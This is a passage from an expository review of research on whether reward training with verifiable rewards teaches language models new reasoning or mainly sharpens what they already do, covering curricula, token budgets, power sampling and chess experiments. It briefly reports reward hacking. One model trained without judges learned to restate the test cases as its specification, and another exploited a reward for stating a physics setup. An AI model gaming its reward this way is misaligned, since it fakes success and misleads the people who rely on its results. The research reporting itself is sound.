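Some of the successes are also in doubt. A specification passed if it compiled, agreed with the test cases and satisfied several AI judges. Experts reviewed 100 accepted specifications from the reward-trained models and found that 10 were wrong. The error rate could be higher on the hardest problems, where correct specifications are rare.

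The judges were still necessary. When the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model without them, it learned to restate the given test cases as the specification. By the end of that run, 84.7% of its training attempts earned the reward, but only 20.0% of its attempts at the test problems passed the full check.

As in Manufactoria, the reward gave partial credit. A specification earned 0.1 if it did not compile, 0.2 if it failed its test cases, and 0.4 if the judges found its overall quality lacking. In 37% of the groups of specification attempts, no attempt earned full marks, so a pass-or-fail reward would have taught the model nothing from them. With partial credit, scores differed within 88% of those groups, so the model could still learn from them. The model also practiced repairing its failed attempts using error messages and the judges' comments, which gave it much more information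 than whether an attempt was right or wrong.

### How much a teacher supplies

Another way to get past groups in which every attempt fails is to show the model a few solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the start of each of three training rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts per training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them. They then ran GRPO on problems in a difficulty range chosen to suit the model.

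On two years of AIME problems and MATH500, an easier set, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The contrast was sharpest for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, where the starting model scored 73.6%, compared with 55.4% after ordinary reward training and 88.0% after the curriculum.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from reward. Even twenty solutions could matter, because reward can amplify a very rare pattern, as Tsilivis and colleagues showed with parity. But the teacher's instructions were to check the work halfway through, consider an alternative method and confirm that the argument held together. A model that picked up these habits might solve more problems even without reward.

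Cai and colleagues compared only three versions of each model: the starting model, one with ordinary reward training and one with the full curriculum. Separating the effects of the ingredients would require at least two more versions, one with the teacher's solutions but no reward training and one with the selected problems but no teacher. The study shows that the whole procedure can extend coverage, but it is weak evidence that reward does so by itself.

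Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already learned to reason at length, yet it solved 0% of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. Many of its responses may have run out of tokens. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish within the token limit.

### Longer budgets and chains of attempts

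Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, agree that many experiments show only selection, but they attribute this to experimental setups with response limits below about 8,000 tokens, narrow sets of training problems and pass-or-fail rewards. Under these conditions, the easiest way to earn more reward is to repeat attempts that already work.

With a larger token budget, the model can instead chain together skills it already has, such as solving part of a problem, checking the result and revising the plan. Setlur and Kumar's argument relies on models often being better at checking an answer than at finding one. A response with more rounds of trying and checking is then more likely to end in a correct answer, so reward favors longer chains.

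Suppose a model finds the answer in 10% of its tries and always recognizes whether a try has worked. After a failed try, it has a 30% chance of trying again and otherwise gives up. It will be right about 14% of the time. Giving up never earns a reward and trying again sometimes does, so training makes the model more persistent. If the chance of trying again rises to 95%, accuracy rises to 69%.

The trained model writes responses that the starting model would almost never write. Training raised the chance that the model keeps going through 19 failures in a row from about one in nine billion to 38%. Yet the starting model often took each individual step in the longer response.

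Such a model can solve new problems only if its later tries build on earlier ones, for instance by using an error found in one approach to choose the next. If each try is a fresh start, a chain of 20 tries with a 10% chance each succeeds 88% of the time, the same as 20 separate attempts by the starting model, so pass@1 rises without any gain in coverage.

*e3* (2025), a paper that Setlur and Kumar draw on, describes two phases of training. In the first, lowering the probability of wrong attempts makes responses longer and the model explores more. In the second, the model settles on the best attempts it has found. The paper suggests that studies that found only selection were observing the second phase, either because their token budgets were too small for chaining or because their problems did not require it. Its method raises the difficulty of the problems and the token budget together to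 keep the model exploring.

The budget probably does not fully explain discovery. Setlur and Kumar also tested problems that a fine-tuned model had failed in 256 attempts. Training with pass-or-fail reward rarely led to solutions, but also rewarding useful intermediate steps led to solutions for many of them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the larger model's coverage grew during reward training even as its reasoning shrank from about 1,600 tokens per specification to 400. Discovery therefore does not require longer responses, and partial credit may matter more.

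### The selection view's reply

A defender of the selection view can point out that the models had help in all the clearest successes. The models in Manufactoria and AuXSpec received partial credit, and the curriculum added a teacher. Such help breaks a hard problem into small steps, and each step may be ordinary selection, in which the model happens to write a slightly better attempt and reward makes similar attempts more common.

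If a program works only when the model makes five independent choices correctly, each with a 10% chance, the model will write a working program about once in 100,000 attempts. At 768 attempts per step, as in Manufactoria, it would earn a pass-or-fail reward about once every 130 steps. If each correct choice earns credit, the model can learn all five separately, because the starting model already gets each one right in a tenth of its attempts. Once it gets each choice right 90% of the time, the whole program works 59% of the time.

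An example from Sun and colleagues fits this account. They asked the starting model for a factory that accepts any tape containing blue, red, red, red. The model planned to track how much of the sequence had been matched so far, a standard method in computer science that the trained model also used. But its factory rejected the robot at the first wrong color instead of going back to looking for a blue. In this case, at least, the starting model had the right strategy but made mistakes in carrying it out.

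The 12,800 failures in Manufactoria put a low upper limit on the starting model's average chance of success, but they don't rule out success.

These are good reasons to doubt that reward training invented a new strategy in Manufactoria, but they do not show that gains must stop at the best attempts the starting model samples, as the selection view predicted. If selection can work through a series of intermediate models, each sampling attempts the previous one rarely did, the final model can end up well past that point. Its progress then depends on whether rewarded steps lead all the way to a solution, as they did for HAS but not for PREPEND.

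### Proofs that nobody had written

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades. One of them, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, called the permanent and the determinant. Both take one number from each row and column, multiply them, and repeat this for every possible choice. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

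This small difference matters for computation. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the grid's size. Researchers had conjectured since the late 1970s that the permanent requires faster growth. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof sets a minimum of 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) operations for an n × n grid, which is more than any polynomial. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker bound that has 5/4 in place of 4/3 (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

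No human had written such a proof, so the models could not have copied one. In another case, OpenAI's system disproved the prevailing expert opinion about the matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows with their size. Many specialists were confident that the exponent was 2, according to Aaronson (2026) in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, but the system proved that it is exactly 9/4.

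Some of the methods also look new. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote in a message that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *Shtetl-Optimized*).

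These results refute the claim that a system built on a language model can never go beyond what people have written, but they do not show that reward training was responsible. A proof can be new as a whole even if the starting model would have been fairly likely to write each step. Search can also find very unlikely solutions without further training. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a correct proof, a million attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and Lean can identify it.

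The published accounts reveal little about where the ability came from. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. It describes what the finished system did without separating the contributions of the large model, its training and its tools.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on an index of many benchmarks began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when leading developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing is only weak evidence that reward training contributed, because anything else the developers changed in the same period could also explain the speedup.

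To isolate the effect of reward training, a developer would have to test the same model before and after it, with the same open problems, tools, number of attempts and computing power. The earlier version might first need some fine-tuning just to operate the tools. None of the accounts of the 2026 proofs cited here includes such a comparison, so the proofs show what whole systems can do, but the case that reward itself leads to discovery has to rest on smaller experiments such as Manufactoria and AuXSpec.

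## The behavioural view: the model finishes in time and errs less often

Manufactoria and AuXSpec gave models tasks they could hardly do. Most reward training instead uses the kind of problem a model can already often solve. The behavioural view is that this training makes the model err less often and finish in time, but teaches it little that is new.

The main evidence comes from Shan Yang, who in October 2026 compared 20 publicly released reward-trained models with their starting models. Yang split each change in pass@1 into three parts, called finishing, reliability and reach.

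### Splitting a gain

An attempt can fail because the model runs out of tokens or because it gives a wrong answer. Accuracy within a budget is therefore f × a, where f is the share of attempts that finish and a is the share of finished attempts that are correct. If the starting model has rates f₀ and a₀ and the trained model has f₁ and a₁, the change in accuracy is

f₁a₁ − f₀a₀ = (f₁ − f₀) × a₁ + f₀ × (a₁ − a₀)

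The first term on the right is the finishing part and the second is the reliability part.

Reach covers problems that one model solves and the other always gets wrong. Each model makes eight attempts at each of n problems. Let U be the problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, and let U′ be the same for the trained model. Then

reach = [ (trained model's accuracy, summed over U) − (starting model's accuracy, summed over U′) ] / n

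The subtraction corrects for luck. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, so each of two equally good models will seem to solve some problems the other cannot. Yang calculates finishing and reliability on the problems outside U and adds the subtracted amount back to reliability, so the three parts sum to the total gain.

Here is an example with invented rates for 100 problems. On 20 of them, the starting model always finishes and is always wrong, while the trained model is right 10% of the time. The rates on the other 80 are:

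| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that finish | 50% | 75% |
| Finished attempts that are correct | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 30% | 60% |

Over all 100 problems, accuracy rises from 24% to 50%, a gain of 26 points. Finishing contributes 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.80, or 16 points, and reliability contributes 0.8 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 8 points. The remaining 2 points come from the 20 problems in U. Suppose 1 of the starting model's 24 points came from problems the trained model always gets wrong. Net reach is then 2 − 1 = 1 point, reliability is 8 + 1 = 9 points, and the total is still 16 + 9 + 1 = 26.

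Four of the 16 points that the formula credits to finishing arise only because both rates rose. Crediting them to reliability instead would give 12 points for finishing and 13 for reliability, so the split is partly a matter of convention when both rates change a lot.

### What changed in the 20 models

Eighteen of the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the other two had 14 and 32 billion. All 20 had been trained on competition mathematics, and all their starting models already wrote long reasoning before answering. Yang tested them on MATH500 and on 300 physics problems. Physics made up about 1% or less of the training data for nearly every model whose developers describe the mix, so the physics problems test what carries over from the training to another subject.

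At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy, counting losses as well as gains. The reward helps explain this, since an unfinished attempt earns nothing and, under a tight budget, finishing is the first thing that separates rewarded attempts from the rest. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) notes that learning can stall when group after group of attempts earns nothing.

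A starting model that runs out of tokens may still be able to solve the problem if given more. Yang picked problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the starting models at 4,000 tokens, then scored fresh attempts by both. The trained models got 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models got 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems picked the same way at 8,000 tokens, the trained models got 65% and the starting models 38%, which rose to 59% with the larger budget.

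Most of the 20 models had trained with much larger budgets than these, however, so the 82% overstates how much finishing matters in normal use. The picture changes when each pair has the budget that the trained model had during training:

| Average change on physics, in points | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 models whose starting model often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| 16 models whose starting model nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
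| All 20 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Reach added another 0.3 points on average. ProRL v2, one of the four models in the first row, had trained with 8,000 tokens. It finished 99% of its attempts, compared with 45% for its starting model, and this increase accounts for its whole 18-point gain. Reliability rose for each of the other 16.

Training does not always make a model quicker. On recent contest problems, a model called QuestA finished 63% of its attempts within its training budget, while its starting model finished 93%. Finishing less often lowered QuestA's score by 17 points, but better reliability raised it by 19.

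The split can also hide improvements in reliability. A model that finishes more often also finishes harder problems, which lower its accuracy on finished attempts. For ProRL v2, reliability appears to fall by 2.6 points, but rises by 2.3 on problems that both models nearly always finished. The same comparison still shows a rise for all 16 models in the second row, and for 12 the rise is too large to attribute to chance. The 16 results are not independent, because the 20 models come from only seven starting models.

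To find out why the trained model was more reliable, Yang took 40 problems that the starting model solved in one to four of its eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. A language model compared a correct solution from the trained model with a failed one from the starting model and identified the step that made the difference. In 12 cases the two differed only in the form of the answer or in grading, which suggests that some of the gain comes from writing answers in a form the checker accepts. The comparison found 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in other attempts by the starting model. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step in a failed attempt but had not carried it through.

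This agrees with *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025), which separates planning a solution from executing it and finds that GRPO mainly improves execution. But a model can write every step of a solution across different attempts and still be unable to combine them in one, so finding the steps separately is weaker evidence than finding whole solutions.

### Problems that only one model solved

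Net reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of four test sets, which included 671 harder physics problems and 276 recent contest problems. Yang also checked 144 cases in which a trained model had solved a physics problem that its starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. In 121 of these cases, the starting model made 56 more attempts at each problem and solved 87 of them. In another 22, the difference between the two models did not recur when both tried again, and in nine it was due to the form of the answer, which left three cases unexplained. Yang read the other 23 cases without running further attempts and found two more, for a total of five out of 144.

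On the harder physics set, the trained models kept more of their exclusive wins. After both sides had made 24 more attempts, the trained models had still solved 162 problems that their starting models had not, while the starting models had solved 70 that the trained models had not, a difference of about five problems per pair. QuestA and another model, KnowRL, had the highest net reach on this set, at 1.8 and 1.5 points. Both had trained with help in the prompt, such as part of a reference solution. This fits the evidence for discovery, in which the clearest successes also came with help, but the two models trained on the same problems, so the choice of problems could also explain their lead.

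The low figures for reach also depend on a strict definition. A problem can count toward the trained model's reach only if the starting model finished all eight attempts without running out of tokens. Under a tight token budget, hardly any problems meet this condition. None of the contest problems did for ProRL v2's starting model, so ProRL v2 could not have shown any reach there. If problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes failed to finish also counted, ProRL v2's reach on physics would be 6.7 points instead of about zero.

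Extra tokens do not fully explain the gain on those problems. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models in the 16 pairs that Yang examined still solved fewer than half of the problems. Yang attributes the gain to changed behaviour because the starting models' attempts contained the decisive step in 56 of the 57 cases where one step decided the result. A supporter of the discovery view could fairly count some of the gain as new solutions.

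The definition favours the behavioural view in another way. If the starting model solves a problem once in eight attempts and the trained model solves it every time, the whole improvement counts as reliability. That is reasonable if the question is what the model knows, but it means "changed behaviour" can include very large gains in what a user can rely on.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

If reward training adds little knowledge, one remedy is to supply the knowledge during training. Yang tried this on physics problems with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an 8-billion-parameter model given a budget of 12,000 tokens.

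Ordinary reward training raised the model's score from 16% to 26% on 87 hard problems kept out of training. The whole gain came from finishing more attempts, since the share that finished rose from 39% to 69% while accuracy on finished attempts stayed at 38%.

The model most often lacked the physical setup, which is the choice of principle and relevant quantities that comes before any algebra. With the correct setup in the prompt, at least one of four attempts earned credit on 57.8% of 116 problems, up from 34.5%. Supplying the setup of a different problem raised that share by only 1.7 points. Yang then tried five ways of building this setup knowledge into the model.

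| How training supplied the setup | Effect during training | New problems, compared with ordinary reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Hints in the prompt, phased out over time | Model stated 92% of the setup, up from 55% | +1 point, within the noise |
| Correct solutions from a model that saw the setup | Solved 59% of the problems concerned, up from 12% | −5 points |
| A section on the setup, written by the model and marked by a judge | Correct sections rose from 29% to 45% | −3 points |
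| Fine-tuning on solutions that open with questions about the setup | 99% of attempts opened with questions | No gain over the starting model |
| A reward for stating the setup | Model learned to exploit the scoring | Not measurable |

The model learned something in each case, but none of the four methods that Yang could evaluate improved on ordinary reward training. Yang's explanation is that finishing in time helps on every problem, so the updates from different problems reinforce each other, whereas a piece of physics helps only where it comes up again. Consistent with this, repeated practice on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on those problems from 10% to 28% but did not change results on 293 other hard problems.

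The experiment was probably too small to settle the question. Training lasted at most 60 updates, each method was run only once, and an effect smaller than about 3 points could have gone undetected. In Manufactoria, the success rate rose sharply only after hundreds of steps, so a run of 60 updates would have ended before the rise.

### Gains that chance could explain

Yang's average gain of under 5 points is much smaller than many of the gains developers have announced, partly because of how the developers measured theirs.

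Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested small reasoning models under uniform conditions. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. A single model's score on the 2024 AIME could vary by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware by up to 8. Each year's AIME set they used has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

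Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also compared announced scores with results from their own tests. The table shows 2024 AIME scores for three models that share a 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, which Hochlehnert and colleagues measured at 28.7%.

| Model | Developers' score | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
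|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

Among the models trained from this starting model, Hochlehnert and colleagues found a robust improvement across benchmarks only for DeepScaleR. However, 30 problems may be too few to detect a gain. They found no significant improvement for STILL-3, but Yang found a gain of 3 points on 300 physics problems (95% interval 1.4 to 4.7). Yang found no measurable change for Open-RS3 either.

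The starting model's score can be wrong too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reward training and found that most had underreported it, because of problems such as a poor answer format or too small a token budget. *Spurious Rewards*, for example, reported 49% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the critique, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, pointed out that a better test setup might raise the trained model's score just as much. Chandak and colleagues agreed that both models should ideally be tested the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released.

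Hochlehnert and colleagues did run such a test on other models, and training from plain base models held up well. One method, Oat-Zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 64.3% to 79.4%, but its score on the 2025 AIME only from 8.7% to 8.8%. Familiarity with the older problems may partly explain this. When Tu and colleagues gave the same base model only the first 80% of each problem, it still reached the right answer 58% of the time on MATH500, but never on the 2025 AIME.

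Measurement error therefore accounts for some of the reported gains but not all of them. The results from base models also show a limit of Yang's study, whose starting models had already learned to reason at length from worked solutions. We can infer little from its small average gain about jumps like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 62 points, which began from a plain text predictor. Yang included one base model and its trained version for contrast. In that pair, training lowered the share of attempts that finished within 2,000 tokens from 98% to 65%, because the model had learned to write longer solutions.

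### Is finishing in time a skill?

An opponent of the behavioural view can accept all of Yang's numbers and still object to calling the change behavioural. A student who solves a problem in an hour usually understands it better than one who needs a day. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly measures a problem's difficulty by the average number of tokens a model needs to reach its first correct solution. By that measure, a model that needs fewer tokens after training has become better at the problem.

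Yang concedes that finishing in time is not fully separable from knowledge, because committing to the right approach is a skill. Yang claims only that training adds few steps the starting model did not already write. In the 8-billion-parameter experiment, training halved the number of words like "wait" and "actually" in each solution, but accuracy did not change on problems the model finished both before and after training. This suggests that the model mostly dropped needless hesitation and did not get better at choosing an approach.

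Setlur and Kumar would expect more from training that teaches a model to chain attempts and checks, because such a model should keep improving when it has more tokens than it had in training. Yang's 20 models include one from their project, e3. On physics at its training budget, that model gained 3.4 points, all from finishing in time, and its net reach was slightly negative. But this is a weak test of their idea, because the starting model ran out of tokens so often on the contest problems that only five of the 276 could have counted toward reach.

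Larger token budgets better show whether the trained models are merely faster. When Yang raised each pair's budget one step above the training budget, the trained model was more reliable than its starting model in 18 of the 20 cases but finished more often in only 11. Most of the trained models therefore kept an advantage that extra tokens did not give their starting models.

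## How much of the gain is available without rewarding correctness

If reward training only selects among patterns a model already has, other ways of favoring the strong ones should raise accuracy about as much. Several of these methods use the model's own probabilities instead of an answer key, so they work only to the extent that its more likely responses are more often correct.

### A vote among chess players

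The simplest method is to lower the temperature, which Zhang and colleagues tested on chess. They trained small language models, with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in records of games from the website Lichess. The models were given no board or list of the rules. One was trained only on games between players rated at most 1,000, and two others had limits of 1,300 and 1,500. The researchers rated each model from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

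At a temperature close to 0, the programs with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at around 1,500, because a program at low temperature plays the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote among its players. By the averaging argument, a program that samples from the mixture of its players cannot play this well. Suppose each player has a 40% chance of finding the best move in a position and a 10% chance of making each of six different mistakes. A program that copies these players finds the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and every time near temperature 0, since the best move is the most common one.

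A low temperature helps most in a few positions. In 100 games by the 1,000-limit program, it raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The program with the 1,500 limit did not play above 1,500. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were not varied enough, and players' choices in common positions varied less in that dataset than in the other two. On their account, a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, which a vote removes, but the same relationship does not hold between 1,500- and 2,000-rated players. They also say that their result is not evidence that models can find solutions beyond human experts.

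### Sharpening whole responses

A chess move takes only a few characters, whereas a solution to a mathematics problem can take thousands of tokens. A low temperature sharpens each token choice separately, without regard to what is likely to follow. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sharpening the probabilities of whole responses instead. If p(y) is the model's probability of writing the complete response y, they sample from the power distribution

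p_α(y) = p(y)^α / (the sum of p(y′)^α over all responses y′)

where α is greater than 1. At α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

A two-step example shows how this differs from a low temperature. Suppose a model starts a solution by factoring with probability 40%, and then always continues in the same way. With probability 60% it starts by expanding, and then picks one of three continuations with equal probability. The factoring response is the likeliest of the four, at 40% against 20% for each of the others. Setting α = 2 squares the probabilities of whole responses, and a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step:

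| Response | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor, then the only continuation | 40% | 31% | 57% |
| Expand, then one of three continuations | 20% each | 23% each | 14% each |

The low temperature makes the most likely response rarer because that response doesn't start with expanding, which is the more likely first step. The power distribution makes it more common because it weights whole responses, and the probability of expanding is split among three continuations. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a likely early step can leave a model with no clear way to continue.

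The sum over all possible responses is far too large to compute, so Karan and Du use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard way to sample without computing that sum. Their program writes a draft, picks a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps the old or the new version, with odds that depend on each version's p^α and on how likely the rewriting step is to produce it. The draft grows in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewrites per block. Given enough rewrites, the results would follow the power distribution exactly. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but needs no training or answer key.

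Karan and Du compared it with GRPO training on mathematics problems, using MATH500 and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
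| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 86% of the MATH500 gain from reward training. On programming, which the reward training did not cover, these models scored higher with power sampling than with reward training. The Phi comparison is not very informative because reward training barely changed that model's MATH500 score.

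These results strongly support the selection view, but most of the improvement did not require the new algorithm. Lowering the temperature alone recovered 67% of the MATH500 gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 54% for Qwen2.5-7B. Using temperature 1 as the baseline therefore credits reward training and power sampling with an improvement that a lower temperature can provide.

### Likely responses and correct ones

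*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that the samplers do not reach the power distribution and that their gains have a simpler source. When Karan and Du's procedure was run for 400 steps at high α, it behaved like a hill climber, accepting rewrites mainly because they were more likely and then getting stuck. A later method, Power-SMC, extends many drafts in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. By the end of one run with 64 drafts, only six distinct beginnings remained.

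A much simpler procedure did about as well as Power-SMC on mathematics. It generates 16 drafts at a low temperature. After every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most likely drafts and replaces the rest with copies of them. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling alone. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored lower than low-temperature sampling alone for all three models tested. Talwar and colleagues did not include Karan and Du's sampler in these accuracy comparisons.

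They also trained models to match the power distribution directly. By the reweighting formula for ideal reward training, rewarding a response with a suitable multiple of its own log-probability turns p into p^α. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% at a low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini gained about 2 points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers. An extra token can never raise a response's probability, so the power distribution favors short responses. The samplers avoid this problem only because they don't match the power distribution exactly.

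The critique changes the explanation for Karan and Du's result, but leaves the practical finding largely intact. On MATH500, picking likely responses raises accuracy without anyone marking the answers. How far this can go depends on how closely likelihood tracks correctness, as Tomihari and Sato (2026) show in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. As α rises, accuracy changes at the rate

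covariance between correctness (1 or 0) and log p(y)

measured over responses from the power distribution. Sharpening helps while correct responses have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones, and hurts when the opposite is true.

Sharpening would hurt accuracy on the parity task of Tsilivis and colleagues, because the full calculation (25% of responses) was less common than either of the two short guesses (37.5% each). With α = 4, full calculations would fall to 9% of responses and accuracy would fall from 62.5% to about 55%. Reward training had the opposite effect because the reward depended on whether a response was correct rather than on how common it was.

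### What it costs to find the likeliest response

Even if a model's most likely response is correct, finding it can take a lot of computation. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) studied how many samples a model needs in order to learn to produce that response reliably. They observe that models are often better at judging answers than at writing them, and use the model's own log-probability to score its responses. They call a new model sharpened if, on all but a small share ε of problems, it gives nearly all its probability to the response that was most likely under the starting model.

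The cost depends on coverage, here meaning the probability that the starting model already gives to its likeliest response, y*. Huang and colleagues define

C = the average over problems of 1 / p(y*)

and prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling from the starting model and reading off its probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C/ε². If the likeliest response has a probability of 1% on every problem, C is 100. If it has a probability of 50% on half the problems and 0.01% on the others, C is about 5,000, nearly all of it from the harder half.

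This condition is hard to meet for long responses. If each token in a 1,000-token response has a probability of 99%, the whole response has a probability of only about 1 in 23,000. Huang and colleagues therefore also analyze the looser goal of producing a response nearly as likely as the likeliest one, which requires much less coverage. In their experiments, drawing 50 responses and keeping the likeliest often beat choosing the likeliest token at every step, across several models and tasks.

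The lower bound applies only to methods that keep sampling from the starting model. Huang and colleagues prove that, under additional assumptions, reinforcement learning can avoid the bound if it samples from the model as it changes and deliberately explores. This matches the discovery view's explanation of Manufactoria, where each intermediate model sampled programs that the previous one rarely wrote. Theory therefore gives no reason to expect that sharpening the starting model will reproduce everything that repeated rounds of training can achieve.

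### Power sampling on harder problems

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested sharpening on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Applying GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Base raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then tried to reproduce the gain by changing only how the base model generates text, with a limit of 8,192 tokens throughout. They also ran power sampling on a larger model, using the problems from two of those years.

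| Model and test | Temperature 0.6 | Likeliest token each time | Power sampling | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling produced no consistent gain. It raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is highly predictable, so a method that favors likely text can produce repetitive output.

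Power sampling helped on MATH500, but it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reward training across three pairs of models, compared with Karan and Du's 86%. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, because sampling at a temperature of 0.6 already sharpens the starting model. With Karan and Du's low-temperature scores as the baseline, power sampling recovers 61% and 70% of the remaining gain for their two Qwen models. The rest of the difference may come from the models or from stronger reward training. Given eight attempts per problem, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 400 of 500 problems with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling, so the benefit of power sampling was greater reliability on problems the model could already solve.

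### Borrowing a few tokens

Nearly every response from the reward-trained Qwen3-4B begins with the word "Alright". Making the starting model begin with this word and then generate the rest freely raised its AIME accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from reward training. The word adds no mathematical knowledge, so this part of the gain must come from abilities the starting model already had. The effect depends on the exact wording, as forcing "Alright, I" raised accuracy to only 11.6%.

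The researchers then used the reward-trained model's tokens beyond the opening. At each step, both models predicted the next token from the same text. If their most likely tokens differed, the program used the reward-trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the starting model. About 4% of tokens came from the reward-trained model, yet accuracy reached 18.4%.

| What the starting model received | AIME pass@1 | Share of the gain |
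|---|---|---|
| No help | 10.0% | 0% |
| The opening "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", then its own likeliest token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% | 51% |
| The reward-trained model's token wherever they disagreed | 18.4% | 90.5% |

The 90.5% has a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. The borrowed tokens come from the reward-trained model, which reads the whole response so far before each choice, so the result does not mean that 90% of the gain is available without reward training. Responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 interventions per response, which could provide a lot of guidance. The interventions also nearly doubled the length of the responses.

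Simple rules did not reproduce this guidance. The reward-trained model writes "Wait" about six times per response, often before checking its work, but a rule that forced the starting model to write "Wait" at certain points cut accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful responses, about three-quarters of the text changes were ordinary rewording. The benefit seems to come from choosing the right word for the context, and using the starting model's most likely tokens recovered only a small part of it.

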